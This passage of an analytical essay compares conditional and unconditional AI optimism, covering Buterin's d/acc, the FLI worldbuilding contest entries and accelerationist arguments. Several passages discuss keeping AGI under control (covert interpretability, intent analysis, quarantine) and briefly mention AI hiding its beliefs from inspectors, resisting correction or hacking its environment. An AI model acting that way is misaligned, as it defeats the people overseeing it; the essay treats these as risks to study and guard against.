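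Buterin proposed changing the surroundings instead. He imagined a virus that kills 45% of the people it infects and spreads from each of them to 18 others, and guessed that filters and ultraviolet light could cut its spread by half or more. If they cut it by half, each case would still lead to nine more. To stop the outbreak, masks, vaccines and other measures would have to prevent about 89% of the remaining infections. In his scenario, the filters mainly slow the virus down while people make a vaccine.

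Even a technology that is clearly defensive can stop working. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports Buterin's warning that advances in AI could weaken the cryptography behind encrypted messages and blockchains. The cyber defences he favours, including zero-knowledge proofs, are based on cryptography.

The computer scientist Wei Dai accepted Buterin's framework but thought AI itself would probably favour attackers. He argued, in 80,000 Hours' summary, that AI will speed up research in every direction, and that one field in which attack beats defence could be enough to destroy the world. If there are ten fields, and each has an independent 0.9 chance of favouring defence, the chance that all ten do is only about 0.35. Buterin answered that strength in one field can make up for weakness in another. Cannons made castles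 useless, but it isn't clear that warfare as a whole now favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He worried more about the transition, when sudden advances upset old balances.

His answer works only if people survive the first attack. People who lost their castles could build something better, just as people who damaged the ozone layer had time to ban the chemicals responsible. Nielsen raised the possibility of "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. If no such recipes exist, he thought d/acc very sensible. If they do, it is a good start, but the only safe policy may be to avoid learning them. Nobody knows whether they exist, so whether d/acc is enough depends on an unknown fact about nature as well as on what people do.

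### Will the defences be ready?

Buterin himself raised the problem of short timelines in the 80,000 Hours interview and called it a fair criticism. He said he gave some weight to timelines of five, 50 and 500 years, and that it made sense to prepare for all of them. Work on the 50-year problems would also show people why they were trying to gain time. He thought then that AI had advanced more slowly over the past year than many had expected. By November 2026 he was contrasting the chatbots of 2024 with AI that had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

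Some of the defences are late mainly for reasons other than technical difficulty. Buterin told Wiblin that many useful measures against pandemics would need no coercion and perhaps $5 billion of government money at most, but governments still weren't taking them. Much of the private money came from a windfall that nobody can count on happening again. In 2021 somebody gave Buterin a large quantity of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, and he passed much of it to a Covid relief group in India. He expected the group to get at most $25 million for it, but it got about $470 million, and part of that went to Balvi, a fund for open-source work on airborne disease.

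Nielsen pointed out that markets supply too little safety because it is often a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they pay. Covid vaccine makers kept almost none of the value they created, and he thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin's first essay appealed mostly to builders' values and didn't explain how to change what they earn.

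The sequel gave a partial answer. Liability would create customers for defence. For open-source projects that can't charge anyone, Buterin proposed "deep funding". Jurors compare two projects at a time and judge which contributed more to some third project. Each juror judges only a small random sample of these comparisons. Competing AI models fill in the rest, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight. Deep funding is a way to divide money fairly, but somebody still has to provide the money.

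Existing defences can also be too slow. During the war in Gaza, users complained that Community Notes sometimes appeared a day after a false post, when most readers had already made up their minds. The system needs votes from people who usually disagree, and those take time to collect.

### Who decides?

Most of d/acc needs no central decision. Companies and volunteers build defences, and courts award damages. The pause is different because three international bodies would control it. Any one of them could halt industrial AI everywhere by refusing to sign. That favours caution, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever controls one of the bodies. The all-or-nothing design limits abuse, since a government that blocked its rivals' machines would also shut down its own.

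Buterin had himself given one of the best arguments against such a system in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he said that stopping superintelligence would take something like global government, and that once such power existed, many people would try to seize it for other purposes. The limits he wrote into the soft pause look like an attempt to answer this, but they don't settle how rival powers would agree to set it up. *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, November 2026) reports that Buterin considers it hopeless to try to slow AI. If so, he no longer expects anyone to use his second measure.

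Buterin's latest restatement, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), is mostly about who should hold the power. The writer Scott Alexander described a "plan C", in which the more responsible AI companies race ahead, build dangerous AI before anyone else and spend their lead making it safe. Buterin wrote that this is "basically the exact same thing" as openly trying to dominate the world. In both cases, he argued, people decide that they are the good guys and speed up. He said he had only medium confidence in this argument. In 2025 he made a similar objection to a proposal that the United States win the AI race and then force limits on China. Amodei's hope that democracies can use a few years' lead to build AI carefully is open to the same objection.

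Alexander's position is more cautious than plan C alone suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause, which he calls plan A. Alexander objected to making "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA) the main strategy. The dispute is largely about what careful people should do while no global pause exists.

Buterin's alternative is to distribute the capability more widely. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he wants more defensive capacity, wider access to models that anyone can download, and "split model weights", presumably so that no single holder can run a model alone. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks and international oversight to his proposals. Wider access makes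 a monopoly less likely, but it also gives attackers better tools. Whether that is a good trade depends on how far defences have developed by the time access widens.

### Praise from both sides

Journalists disagreed about what the 2023 essay was replying to. Fortune (2023) presented it as a response to a manifesto the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier. A columnist at the cryptocurrency outlet Unchained connected it to the fight at OpenAI, whose board had just tried to fire Sam Altman. The columnist described the fight as one between accelerationists and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, many of whom worry about AI. Buterin mentioned both events in his opening paragraphs.

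Wiblin thought the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that warns of AI catastrophe, had shared approvingly. But they may have agreed with different parts of its 10,000 words. An accelerationist could applaud the passages on the harm done by delay and on overcautious drug regulators, and someone afraid of AI could applaud the section on extinction. Buterin asked whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing, but he left it as a question. Both camps could like the essay and still disagree about whether a company should train its next model.

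Wiblin suggested to Buterin, as a cynical reading, that people loved the essay because it hadn't chosen a side. Buterin replied that there are more choices than going faster or slower, and that he could do more good by suggesting what people should build. This is a fair answer for someone choosing between a job in air filtering and one in advertising, but it doesn't cover what governments should do about the most powerful models, which is why he needed the sequel.

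The two camps probably shared one belief. Buterin took the danger of a totalitarian world government as seriously as the danger of extinction, and both men suspected that distrust of authority was behind much of the quarrel over AI. Accelerationists also still listen to Buterin. In May 2026 Andreessen's firm published *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), an interview about "sanctuary technology", which provides safety without taking away people's freedom.

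The "/acc" label helped Buterin reach builders. He thought the AI safety movement mostly told developers to stop and e/acc told them they were already heroes, whereas he could offer them something to do. He described d/acc to accelerationists as a more selective subspecies of e/acc, and to effective altruists as a new name for their own idea of differential technology development, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Nielsen observed that the visions that survive have all had good labels, but that they also tend to attract tribes, and "tribe is often the enemy of good thought".

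The label also makes the conditions easy to lose, because the "d" has four meanings and someone can choose "decentralised" and forget "defensive". By 2025 Buterin was complaining about people who called themselves d/acc and described their focus as "OFFENSE". He had seen something similar at Ethereum, where people responded to his blog posts with about 10% new behaviour and 90% new descriptions of what they were already doing. He told Wiblin that good memes need teeth. Of his own proposals, liability comes closest to providing that enforcement, since a court can award damages for the harm a product did whatever its maker called it.

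## What happens when a contest stipulates that AGI went well?

Buterin started from the present and asked what people should build first. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute started from the other end. It ran a contest in worldbuilding, which means constructing a detailed and consistent imagined world, and it told entrants in advance that the world had turned out well. They had to work out how. The ground rules were:

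- The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing quickly, and AI is transforming the world one sector at a time.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising.
- There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
- The world isn't dystopian, and the future looks bright.

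First prize was $20,000. The base amounts for all prizes, including up to five discretionary ones, add up to $70,000, but larger teams received more (a team of five got double), so the total could reach $100,000. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams entered, made up of 352 people from 44 countries, and 20 teams became finalists.

Each entry had four parts. Entrants wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one statistic for every year, though the organisers would accept as few as ten years. They also wrote two short stories about a day in somebody's life in 2045, answered 14 questions and made a picture, a video or some music.

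A stipulation is a condition that a scenario assumes is met without showing how. The organisers ruled out catastrophe and dystopia but also asked entrants to explain how their worlds had avoided them, so these rules were not simply stipulations. The first of the 14 questions was how, given the risks, their world had kept AGI "safe and controlled, at least so far". Others covered how it had avoided an AI arms race and whether one AI system was much more powerful than the rest.

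In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, one of the organisers, admitted to "a little bit of tension" between the power of AGI and a world that still looked so much like the present. He said that resolving it was "part of the job", and that this included explaining how people had kept control of AGI. But entrants had at most 250 words to answer the safety question, about 4% of the maximum length of all the stories and answers together. They could explain more in the timeline, but a careless entrant could get through the question with a sentence about international cooperation.

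The institute hoped the answers would produce policies as well as good stories, and an earlier exercise gave it some reason to. Aguirre described a 2019 meeting where 40 or 50 people built a future world under similar rules. They came up with AI assistants that have a legal duty, like a doctor's or lawyer's, to act in their user's interest, and the idea led to two published papers. Legislators could impose such a duty, which makes it a usable condition.

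### Playing on easy mode

When the institute announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, many of the 55 comments were about the rules. Several commenters thought no plausible story could satisfy them. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, which would leave no room for five years of steady change under the same three great powers.

A commenter who thought takeoff might be slower responded with an estimate based on one definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over eight years (about 9% growth a year) before it first doubles over two. If AGI arrives halfway through the eight-year doubling, society has the remaining four years plus the two-year doubling, or about six years with AGI before growth becomes explosive. Another commenter, Czynski, replied that even this would badly upset the balance of power.

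One of the organisers said they had wanted a scenario that was interesting but not too interesting, and had tried to change one thing at a time. The organiser also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which then gave about a 20% chance that takeoff would last more than 60 months, as the contest assumed. The chance that such a takeoff would also go well was lower still. Two commenters suggested that the scenario could still happen if a superintelligence already existed but held itself back because people had asked it to. That explanation assumes an AI that does what people ask, and so assumes that alignment is already solved.

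The most useful criticism came from a commenter with the username kokotajlod. He didn't object to stipulating a good future, but he worried that entrants would reach it by making favorable assumptions about things nobody can control, such as how hard alignment is or how fast AI improves, until they were on "easy mode". He compared this to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about Covid. They would have imagined a less infectious virus and masks that worked better. A government guided by those stories might have ordered lockdowns harsh enough to damage the economy but too mild to stop the disease.

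Bayes' rule shows that this can happen even if every entrant is honest. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that alignment is easy. The future goes well with probability 0.8 if it is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. Among the futures that go well, the share in which alignment was easy is

$$P(\text{easy}\mid\text{good}) = \frac{0.8\times 0.2}{0.8\times 0.2 + 0.1\times 0.8} = \frac{0.16}{0.24} \approx 0.67$$

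There is a one-in-five chance that alignment is easy, but it is easy in two-thirds of the futures where AGI goes well. A contest that admits only those futures will therefore tend to make alignment look easier than it is. People who want to use the entries as plans also need to know what to do if alignment isn't easy, which is 80% likely.

The commenter suggested telling entrants to make realistic assumptions about facts people can't control, then describe actions that would still lead to a good outcome. Those actions could be very hard to carry out, because people can aim at something difficult. An organiser agreed that success through human effort was more interesting than success through luck, and said the team would consider adjusting the rules. The ground rules on the contest's page don't include the change.

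Czynski went much further and called the whole project dishonest. He argued that any truly good future would frighten people today, as the present would frighten Benjamin Franklin, so a contest for familiar-looking futures could only produce propaganda. Another commenter defended unlikely stories by comparing them to a rocket company's plans, which sound absurd at first and sometimes come true. That is a fair defence of a story whose steps somebody could take, but not of one that depends on alignment turning out to be easy.

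The same defender noticed that the rules allowed an entrant to describe a world that never solves alignment and is heading for disaster in 2050. Because the timeline stops in 2045, readers would see only the years in which life improves. He thought the judges would mark such an entry down because it didn't describe a future worth aspiring to.

### Four ways to keep AGI under control

Mako Yass, who has a background in programming and philosophy, entered partly because people kept saying the rules were impossible to meet. He won first prize with "To Light". In his world, researchers learn to decode how an AI stores its knowledge, which lets them question it without its knowing. They might discover, for example, that a new system expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release. Governments frightened by such a finding form a worldwide alliance, which builds a safe AGI.

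"To Light" therefore gives rival powers a reason to cooperate. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on his entry, Yass said that before the contest he couldn't see any solution to the geopolitical problem, and that he now had a possible one, with no guarantee it would work. He was also unsure what would make AI companies look for such alarming results, other than their staff not wanting to die.

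The episode explains the technical side less fully. A test that shows one AI is dangerous doesn't make the next one safe, and the episode says only that the alliance succeeds in making it safe. An AI that expected an inspection might also hide what it believed. Developers kept building AI from large language models, and Yass thought this could make it very difficult to get past the part of a system that deals with outsiders, because these models learn to lie before they learn to care what is true.

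CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) announced a second prize for "Core Central", the work of seven researchers from two Cambridge centres that study AI and existential risk. They imagined a single AGI that every government has brought into its administration by 2043. Somewhat like an octopus, it has a central core and many lesser ones that act partly on their own for countries or subjects such as health. The team preferred one AGI to several because two powerful systems with slightly different values might fight, with people caught in the middle.

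One safeguard is "intent analysis", which examines what the system is trying to do and how it plans to do it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about the entry, a team member gave the example of a copyright AI that notices unlicensed music in people's heads and starts erasing it. Its goal of protecting musicians seems harmless, so only an analysis of its plan would reveal the problem. The other safeguard is an organisation of about 10,000 people and parts of the AI itself, which watches for any core that goes wrong.

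The team acknowledged that the organisation can keep an aligned system aligned but can't be responsible for aligning it initially, and that nobody yet has the technical details of intent analysis. "Core Central" explains how safety lasts but assumes that people have already achieved it. That is a big assumption for a world that puts one AI inside every government, because it would have no independent system to turn to if the first alignment had failed. Buterin would presumably object to the concentration of power even if the alignment had succeeded.

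Jackson Wagner's entry, which also won a prize, starts earlier, with government reform. Governments adopt prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, along with other new ways of making decisions. Countries copy the reforms because they want faster growth. The improved governments can then recognise the danger of misaligned AI and agree on a plan for developing superintelligence safely.

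This explains why governments might act in time, which Amodei mostly left to hope. But Wagner returned to the Future of Life Institute thread to admit that he, too, had made success look too easy. His story made the reforms sound effortless and inevitable, but he thought they were "a bit of a longshot" and would take hard work from many people. He hoped the story would inspire some of that work.

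Wagner was surprised by how gloomy many of the other entries were about large companies and the climate. But he thought many contestants wrote too optimistically about alignment by default because they didn't realise it was difficult. If he was right, many entrants answered the safety question by describing a precaution without seeing why it might fail.

"Hall of Mirrors", which won a third prize, doesn't depend on anyone solving alignment. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, created it with Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith. Their world has one AGI, called Siren, which DeepMind keeps in quarantine. Siren composes music and has written books on a few selected topics. DeepMind screens everyone who comes near it and monitors even people who have only heard its music. Everyone else uses narrower AI, which can do most office work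 and has trapped much of the population in separate media bubbles.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on the entry, Vassar said that allowing Siren more than the tiniest influence would allow the world to end almost immediately. He thought quarantine was necessary because nobody could make thousands of years' worth of philosophical progress in two decades. So of the four entries, his explains most directly how people kept AGI under control, which was by quarantining it.

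The lock holds partly through luck. AGI research is expensive, political quarrels have cut its funding, and most people can't tell Siren from the AI they use every day, so hardly anyone tries to build another. Vassar expected that the world would eventually need something more permanent. His 2045 scenario assumes that Siren is the only AI that could do important original mathematics, but AI systems in general use were already doing that in 2026. kokotajlod had warned entrants not to choose settings such as the speed of AI progress for their convenience.

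### What the author thought of the odds

Vassar also told his interviewer that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop even as fast as it does in his story and for people to handle it well enough to have "more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival".

Vassar's best guess was that AGI would come much more slowly than in "Hall of Mirrors", and that humanity would survive for that reason. Nearly all of his hope came from the case in which AGI is slow. The contest required AGI by 2040, so he had to write a hopeful story about the fast case, which he considered almost hopeless. The story is therefore not evidence that he was optimistic about fast AGI.

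He said he had made several assumptions of surprising good luck but had tried to avoid any with a probability below about 10%. Such assumptions can look reasonable one at a time, but if a story needs three independent ones, each with a 10% chance, the chance of all three is 0.1%. He separately thought it more than 70% likely, and perhaps more than 80%, that the economy and politics he described would fall apart well before reaching the state shown in the story.

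Someone who read only the two short stories would probably not discover any of this. Vassar said they were meant to hint at how unstable the world is, but he also described them as stories about people living very calm lives. An attentive reader might sense that the calm won't last, but probably wouldn't learn that the author gave people in this situation almost no chance without a great deal of contrivance.

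None of the contest's 14 questions asked for a probability. Entries had to be "plausible", which the Future of Life Institute defined as believable and internally consistent, and entrants did not have to stick to the most probable futures. A world with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening can meet that definition if its parts fit together, and Vassar was proud of how well his did. But many people would take "plausible" to mean much more likely than that.

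The institute opened the podcast episode with his opinion, before the host introduces the series, but left it out of the written description and promised "plausible and positive futures" there. If the contest had included a fifteenth question, on how likely the entrants thought their world was and which of its assumptions they doubted most, the entry itself would have contained the same information.

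An organiser had told the forum that the contest was the first step in a larger programme, which would try other sets of constraints. The institute later ran a contest called Superintelligence Imagined, with five prizes of $10,000 for creative educational materials about superintelligence. The brief included the risks and the implications for the world, without the premise that somebody had already dealt with them.

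## Why do some advocates reject conditions?

The worldbuilding contest asked entrants how people had made AGI safe. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that holding AI back until somebody has an answer would itself kill people. Naked Capitalism's *Why Are Our Tech Overlords Who Promise Utopia So Eager to Build* (2025) quotes his description of a "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation, which he said has raised living standards for hundreds of years and will keep spiralling upward. He also thought humanity could easily grow to 50 billion people, and Jones (2023) observed that he assumed people would eventually settle other planets.

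Andreessen had tried out many of these ideas that March in an online discussion with founders of e/acc. In the rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he wasn't sure whether he counted as one of them. He said most accelerationists on the left or right want to speed things up to break them, whereas he wanted more growth and better technology. Beff Jezos, a founder whose real name is Guillaume Verdon, told him he had "nailed it". Verdon is a physicist who runs the AI hardware company Extropic, and he had written the 2022 notes on e/acc with bayeslord, another founder in the discussion. Andreessen invests in AI companies and Verdon runs one, which is a reason to check their arguments but not to dismiss them.

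### The cost of delay

Andreessen wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", in a passage reprinted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*. He listed car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as causes of death that AI could fix, and called deaths that a held-back AI would have prevented "a form of murder". The argument draws attention to victims nobody can name, such as patients who die a year before the drug that could have saved them arrives. People overlook these deaths, though they notice when a new drug kills a patient.

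In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) objected that nobody was proposing to slow AI in medicine, and asked about the lives AI could end. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because Amodei expects medical breakthroughs to come from very capable general systems, so pausing those would delay cures too.

A rough calculation helps with the second. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose powerful AI would prevent a third of those deaths, so that each year of delay costs 20 million lives. Since about 8 billion people are alive, the delay saves more of them than it costs if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than

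$$\frac{20\text{ million}}{8\text{ billion}} = 0.0025$$

or a quarter of a percentage point. Counting future generations would make extinction much worse and the threshold lower still. Andreessen's argument therefore succeeds if a year of extra work makes AI hardly any safer, and fails if it makes AI even slightly safer. For a vaccine or a solar panel, extinction doesn't come into it, so needless delay is close to a pure loss.

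A better version of the argument counts AI's potential to prevent human extinction as well as cause it. According to The Last Invention's *The Accelerationists* (2025), a podcast episode with Verdon and the investor Reid Hoffman, accelerationists see AI as part of a portfolio of risks and think it lowers the total by removing some dangers even as it adds others. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, and AI would remove them all. To be worthwhile, the year's delay would then have to reduce the risk from AI by 0.35 percentage points instead of 0.25. That increase is small compared with Buterin's estimate of an 8% or 9% chance of a terrible outcome.

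Some advocates also overstate what a pause would stop, since people could keep using the AI they already have. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared stopping AI to halting technology itself, because AI would be the source of nearly all growth. A commenter replied that if basic AI intelligence stayed at 2027 levels, growth would still accelerate to comfortably above 5% a year as people adapted existing AI to robotics and other uses.

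### Learning from mistakes

Accelerationists also argue that people find and fix a technology's harms by using it. Verdon contrasted China, which set one Covid policy for the whole country, with the United States, where each state could try its own and learn from the others. He thought the Americans found a good compromise much faster.

The founding notes give this a mathematical basis. Beff Jezos cited Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which says that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. In a simple case, the gain in one generation is

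$$\Delta \bar{w} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $w$ is the factor by which each type multiplies. Suppose two products have equal numbers of users, and one grows by 20% a year while the other shrinks by 20%. Average fitness is 1 and the variance is 0.04. A year later the better product has 60% of the users, so the average has risen to 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04. If a regulator had made the products identical, the average would not have moved.

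Fitness here means only how fast something spreads. Altman's addictive social media feed is very fit. The theorem gives a reason to expect competition to produce more of whatever spreads, but somebody still has to show that this is good for people.

The argument also assumes that a failure removes only the thing that failed. Suppose 100 companies each try something with a 1% chance of disaster. If a disaster ruins only the company responsible, one company fails on average and the other 99 learn from it. If a single disaster would ruin everybody, the chance of that happening is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Verdon accepted that more variety increases the potential for both harm and benefit, but he did not distinguish between recoverable and unrecoverable harms.

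Vaccines and solar power mostly involve the first kind. Regulators can withdraw a vaccine, and a householder can take down a panel. Many faults in AI are like this too. For example, a developer can correct a chatbot's bad medical advice in days. But another speaker in the 2023 discussion thought it was "amazing" that somebody had leaked a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) onto a file-sharing network. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer can't recall them. An AGI that resisted correction would be a far worse case of the same problem.

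People also can't learn from uses of AI they never see. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, the host discussed AI policy with Matt Perault of Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The host ended the discussion optimistic about finding agreement, but he worried more than Perault about companies that use AI to speed up their research in secret and use untested models internally. He thought some of the resulting harms could be irreversible, and that the only real remedy for those was to prevent them.

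### Who could write the rules?

Anyone who wants safety conditions has to say what they are, and the Beff Jezos notes argue that nobody can, because society is a chaotic system and officials have incomplete information about it and rely on models simple enough for people to understand. Even total surveillance wouldn't solve this, because somebody would still have to understand what it recorded. If the people at the top are corrupt or mistaken, their errors spread to everyone below.

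In the discussion transcribed by diyhpl.us, bayeslord said it took a lot of hubris to think anyone could write down rules to control such a system. He thought it might be possible for tomorrow, or perhaps next week, but called the idea "laughable" over thousands or millions of years.

This is a strong argument against fixing a plan for the whole future, and Buterin's worry that regulation tends to fit the technology of the day supports it. But most of the conditions in Amodei's 2026 essay concern the near future (next week, in bayeslord's terms). A company can test its next model for dangerous abilities, and change the test for the following model, without predicting the next thousand years.

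Unpredictability is also a problem for accelerationists. If nobody can foresee the effects of a modest law, it is hard to see how anybody could know that the machine will keep spiralling upward. Andreessen points to its record, including the claim in the Naked Capitalism extract that in 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before. But markets produced that record together with rules and public spending, including the schools that Romer credited and the treaty that protected the ozone layer. The record also could not include human extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on it.

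Ben Horowitz, a16z's other founder, has a simpler objection to rules. In *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues, 2026), he recalled telling a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating maths. *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) similarly presents AI as code. This is a good reason to doubt that a government could ban the underlying ideas. But an aircraft's autopilot is also code, and regulators test it before it carries passengers. Training the largest models also takes huge data centres, which are easier for a government to find than the maths itself.

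### Conditions as vetoes

Verdon suspected that people who ask for conditions often want control. He argued that a highly varied system is hard to control, so anyone who wants to control AI has a reason to slow it down. Bayeslord said he began to worry in earnest after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He said, in what he called a very loose paraphrase, that Bostrom recommended world government and a "global panopticon" with predictive policing. Bostrom's argument was more conditional than that. He asked what people would need if some future technology made it easy to devastate civilisation, and he left open whether such a technology exists.

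Nuclear power is the best historical evidence for the veto argument. Andreessen blamed the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back from something that might do serious harm even before they have proof. In lines collected by AI for Less Suffering, he claims that its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power. That is doubtful, since scholars usually trace the principle to West German environmental law of the 1970s, much of it about air pollution. But he had a good point about the results, because coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting accidents, and opponents of a reactor could always ask for another study.

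A condition such as "Prove that it's safe" can work as a permanent ban, even if nobody intended one, because it doesn't specify what proof would be enough. It would be much harder to abuse if it included a named test, a deadline for the regulator's answer and an end date for any pause. The comparison also depends on how bad the worst accident could be. Chernobyl made a region uninhabitable, but people elsewhere could learn from it and build safer reactors.

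Rules can also protect big companies, because a company with a large legal department can handle the paperwork more easily than a startup can. Startups are the "Little Tech" in the title of Perault's interview. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers. California's SB 1047 would have done this through a cost threshold, since few startups could afford to train a model above it.

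### Confidence as an investment

Some accelerationists think that stating conditions does harm by making people less hopeful. Lonsdale, an investor who interviewed Verdon, wrote that the stories a society tells itself are "the ones we tend to work toward". Verdon had seen talented friends become depressed about the future, and he called e/acc a "weapon of positivity" designed to change the culture around them. Andreessen thought optimism needed this kind of help because, he speculated, the brain has circuits for fear and curiosity but none for optimism.

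Verdon still gives a lot of attention to "hyperstition", the notion that a story can come true by changing what people do. He spent nearly 20 minutes on it near the start of a July 2026 interview with Hsu, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*.

Lonsdale's evidence is weak. He wrote that the inspiring science fiction of fifty years ago came before the space age, but fifty years before the founding of e/acc was 1972, three years after the first Moon landing. Earlier science fiction did inspire rocket pioneers and would have been a better example.

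The argument works well for solar power. Investors who expected a market built factories, the factories lowered the price, and the low price created the market. With AGI, confidence clearly helps make the technology work, but it makes the technology safe only if some of the investment it attracts goes to safety. In the earlier example, the chances that a technology works, is safe and has its gains shared were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, for a combined chance of 0.24. If confidence raises the first to 0.95 but people take less care and the second falls to 0.5, the combined chance falls slightly, to 0.2375.

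Anton, a speaker in the 2023 discussion, thought confidence should come from results. He said technologists had delivered little power over nature in the past 30 years, and that people would believe in progress once it improved their lives.

### Can acceleration be steered?

Buterin summed up the disagreement in three drawings in 2023. The anti-technology view puts safety behind us and dystopia ahead, while the accelerationist view puts danger behind us and utopia ahead. Buterin's own view also puts danger behind us, but shows several paths forward, some good and some bad. If there is only one path, only speed matters, but if there are several, someone has to choose which to take.

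Buterin and Verdon debated this in an a16z crypto podcast episode, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, Buterin conceded that he did not oppose AGI and that a 400-year delay would be unacceptable. He thought a four-year delay would be worthwhile, because AGI in eight years would be safer than AGI in four, but he questioned whether humanity could choose the eight-year path.

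His two figures fit the earlier calculation rather well. At 20 million lives a year, a four-year delay means 80 million lives lost, so it has to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point to offset them. A 400-year delay means 8 billion lives lost, as many people as are alive today.

Buterin and Verdon both feared concentrated power but disagreed about the remedy. Buterin wanted defensive, decentralised infrastructure, whereas Verdon replied that broad acceleration is the best antidote to monopoly, as MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported. Verdon's remedy works only if rivals keep up. If AI doubles in capability every year, a company that is a year ahead has AI twice as capable as anyone else's. If everybody speeds up to a doubling every three months and the company stays a year ahead, its AI is 16 times as capable. Buterin had told 80,000 Hours that a small lead in AI could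 become a takeover.

Open-source models could shorten the lead. The two men talked about open source, open hardware and locally run AI for about 18 minutes, more than twice as long as they spent on whether to slow AI down. But faster development doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits. Buterin used the phrase "extremely imbalanced acceleration" to describe some people building advanced technology while others in the same city are homeless.

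Verdon made his clearest concessions in an earlier debate with the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy. He granted that governments might ban some technologies. When Leahy said people needed to work on policy and better institutions, Verdon agreed, but said it was "far too early". Leahy then asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* calls the more moderate Verdon of this debate "Actually Based Beff Jezos", to distinguish him from his online persona.

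*My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a LessWrong post, called this a terrible argument and suggested an answer. If an AI told to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft hacked its computer instead, people would probably need to slow down and work out why. That is a condition for stopping, and Buterin's soft pause also depends on warning signs. The remaining disagreement is over when to prepare. Buterin wants to build the means of stopping before the warning comes, while someone who thinks it is far too early for policy has no reason to build them yet.

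a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a repost of the March debate, describes the question as whether AI progress "can or should be steered". Buterin's doubts were mostly about "can". If he is right to doubt it, conditional optimists have a serious problem, because a condition nobody can meet gives little hope. But accelerationists can't make much use of this, since their warning that regulation will slow progress assumes that governments can affect it.

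### Conditions by another name

Andreessen's promise that AI can save lives ends with the words "if we let it". The most famous statement of unconditional optimism therefore contains a condition, which is that governments, regulators and critics must not obstruct AI. This is a real condition by the test that separates conditions from disclaimers, and advocates can work towards meeting it by lobbying for lighter rules.

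He sets no conditions on the people who build AI. A commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* on LessWrong thought the main dividing line was whether a person believes in the "inherently aligning behavior of markets". For someone who does, alignment needs no separate work because competition provides it. Andreessen similarly wrote that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. If they always did, nobody would need to protect competition. But Verdon himself complained in 2023 that some companies were so rich that they could let their culture "fester" without losing to a rival.

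Andreessen also thought that markets would spread the gains. He cited Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, but that figure describes past technologies that competitors could usually copy. More recently, George (2026), in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, dismissed fears of mass unemployment as the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. That belief is mistaken, but AGI, unlike tractors and spreadsheets, could by definition do both the old office work and the new.

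The e/acc founders need fewer conditions partly because they count more futures as good. They declare in their notes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence could carry on in machines. They expected conscious machines to outcompete unconscious ones, so they saw no need to worry about a universe full of "zombie" AI. They also wanted to follow the "will of the universe", which they thought favours civilisations that capture more energy. Even if physics does favour some future, people can still ask whether they want it. A reader illustrated this with the story of a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

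| What the promise depends on | Who has to make it true | How accelerationists treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments leave AI alone | Legislators and regulators | As a demand |
| Markets stay competitive | Nobody in particular | Mostly as a fact about markets |
| What spreads also benefits people | Nobody in particular | As a fact about markets or evolution |
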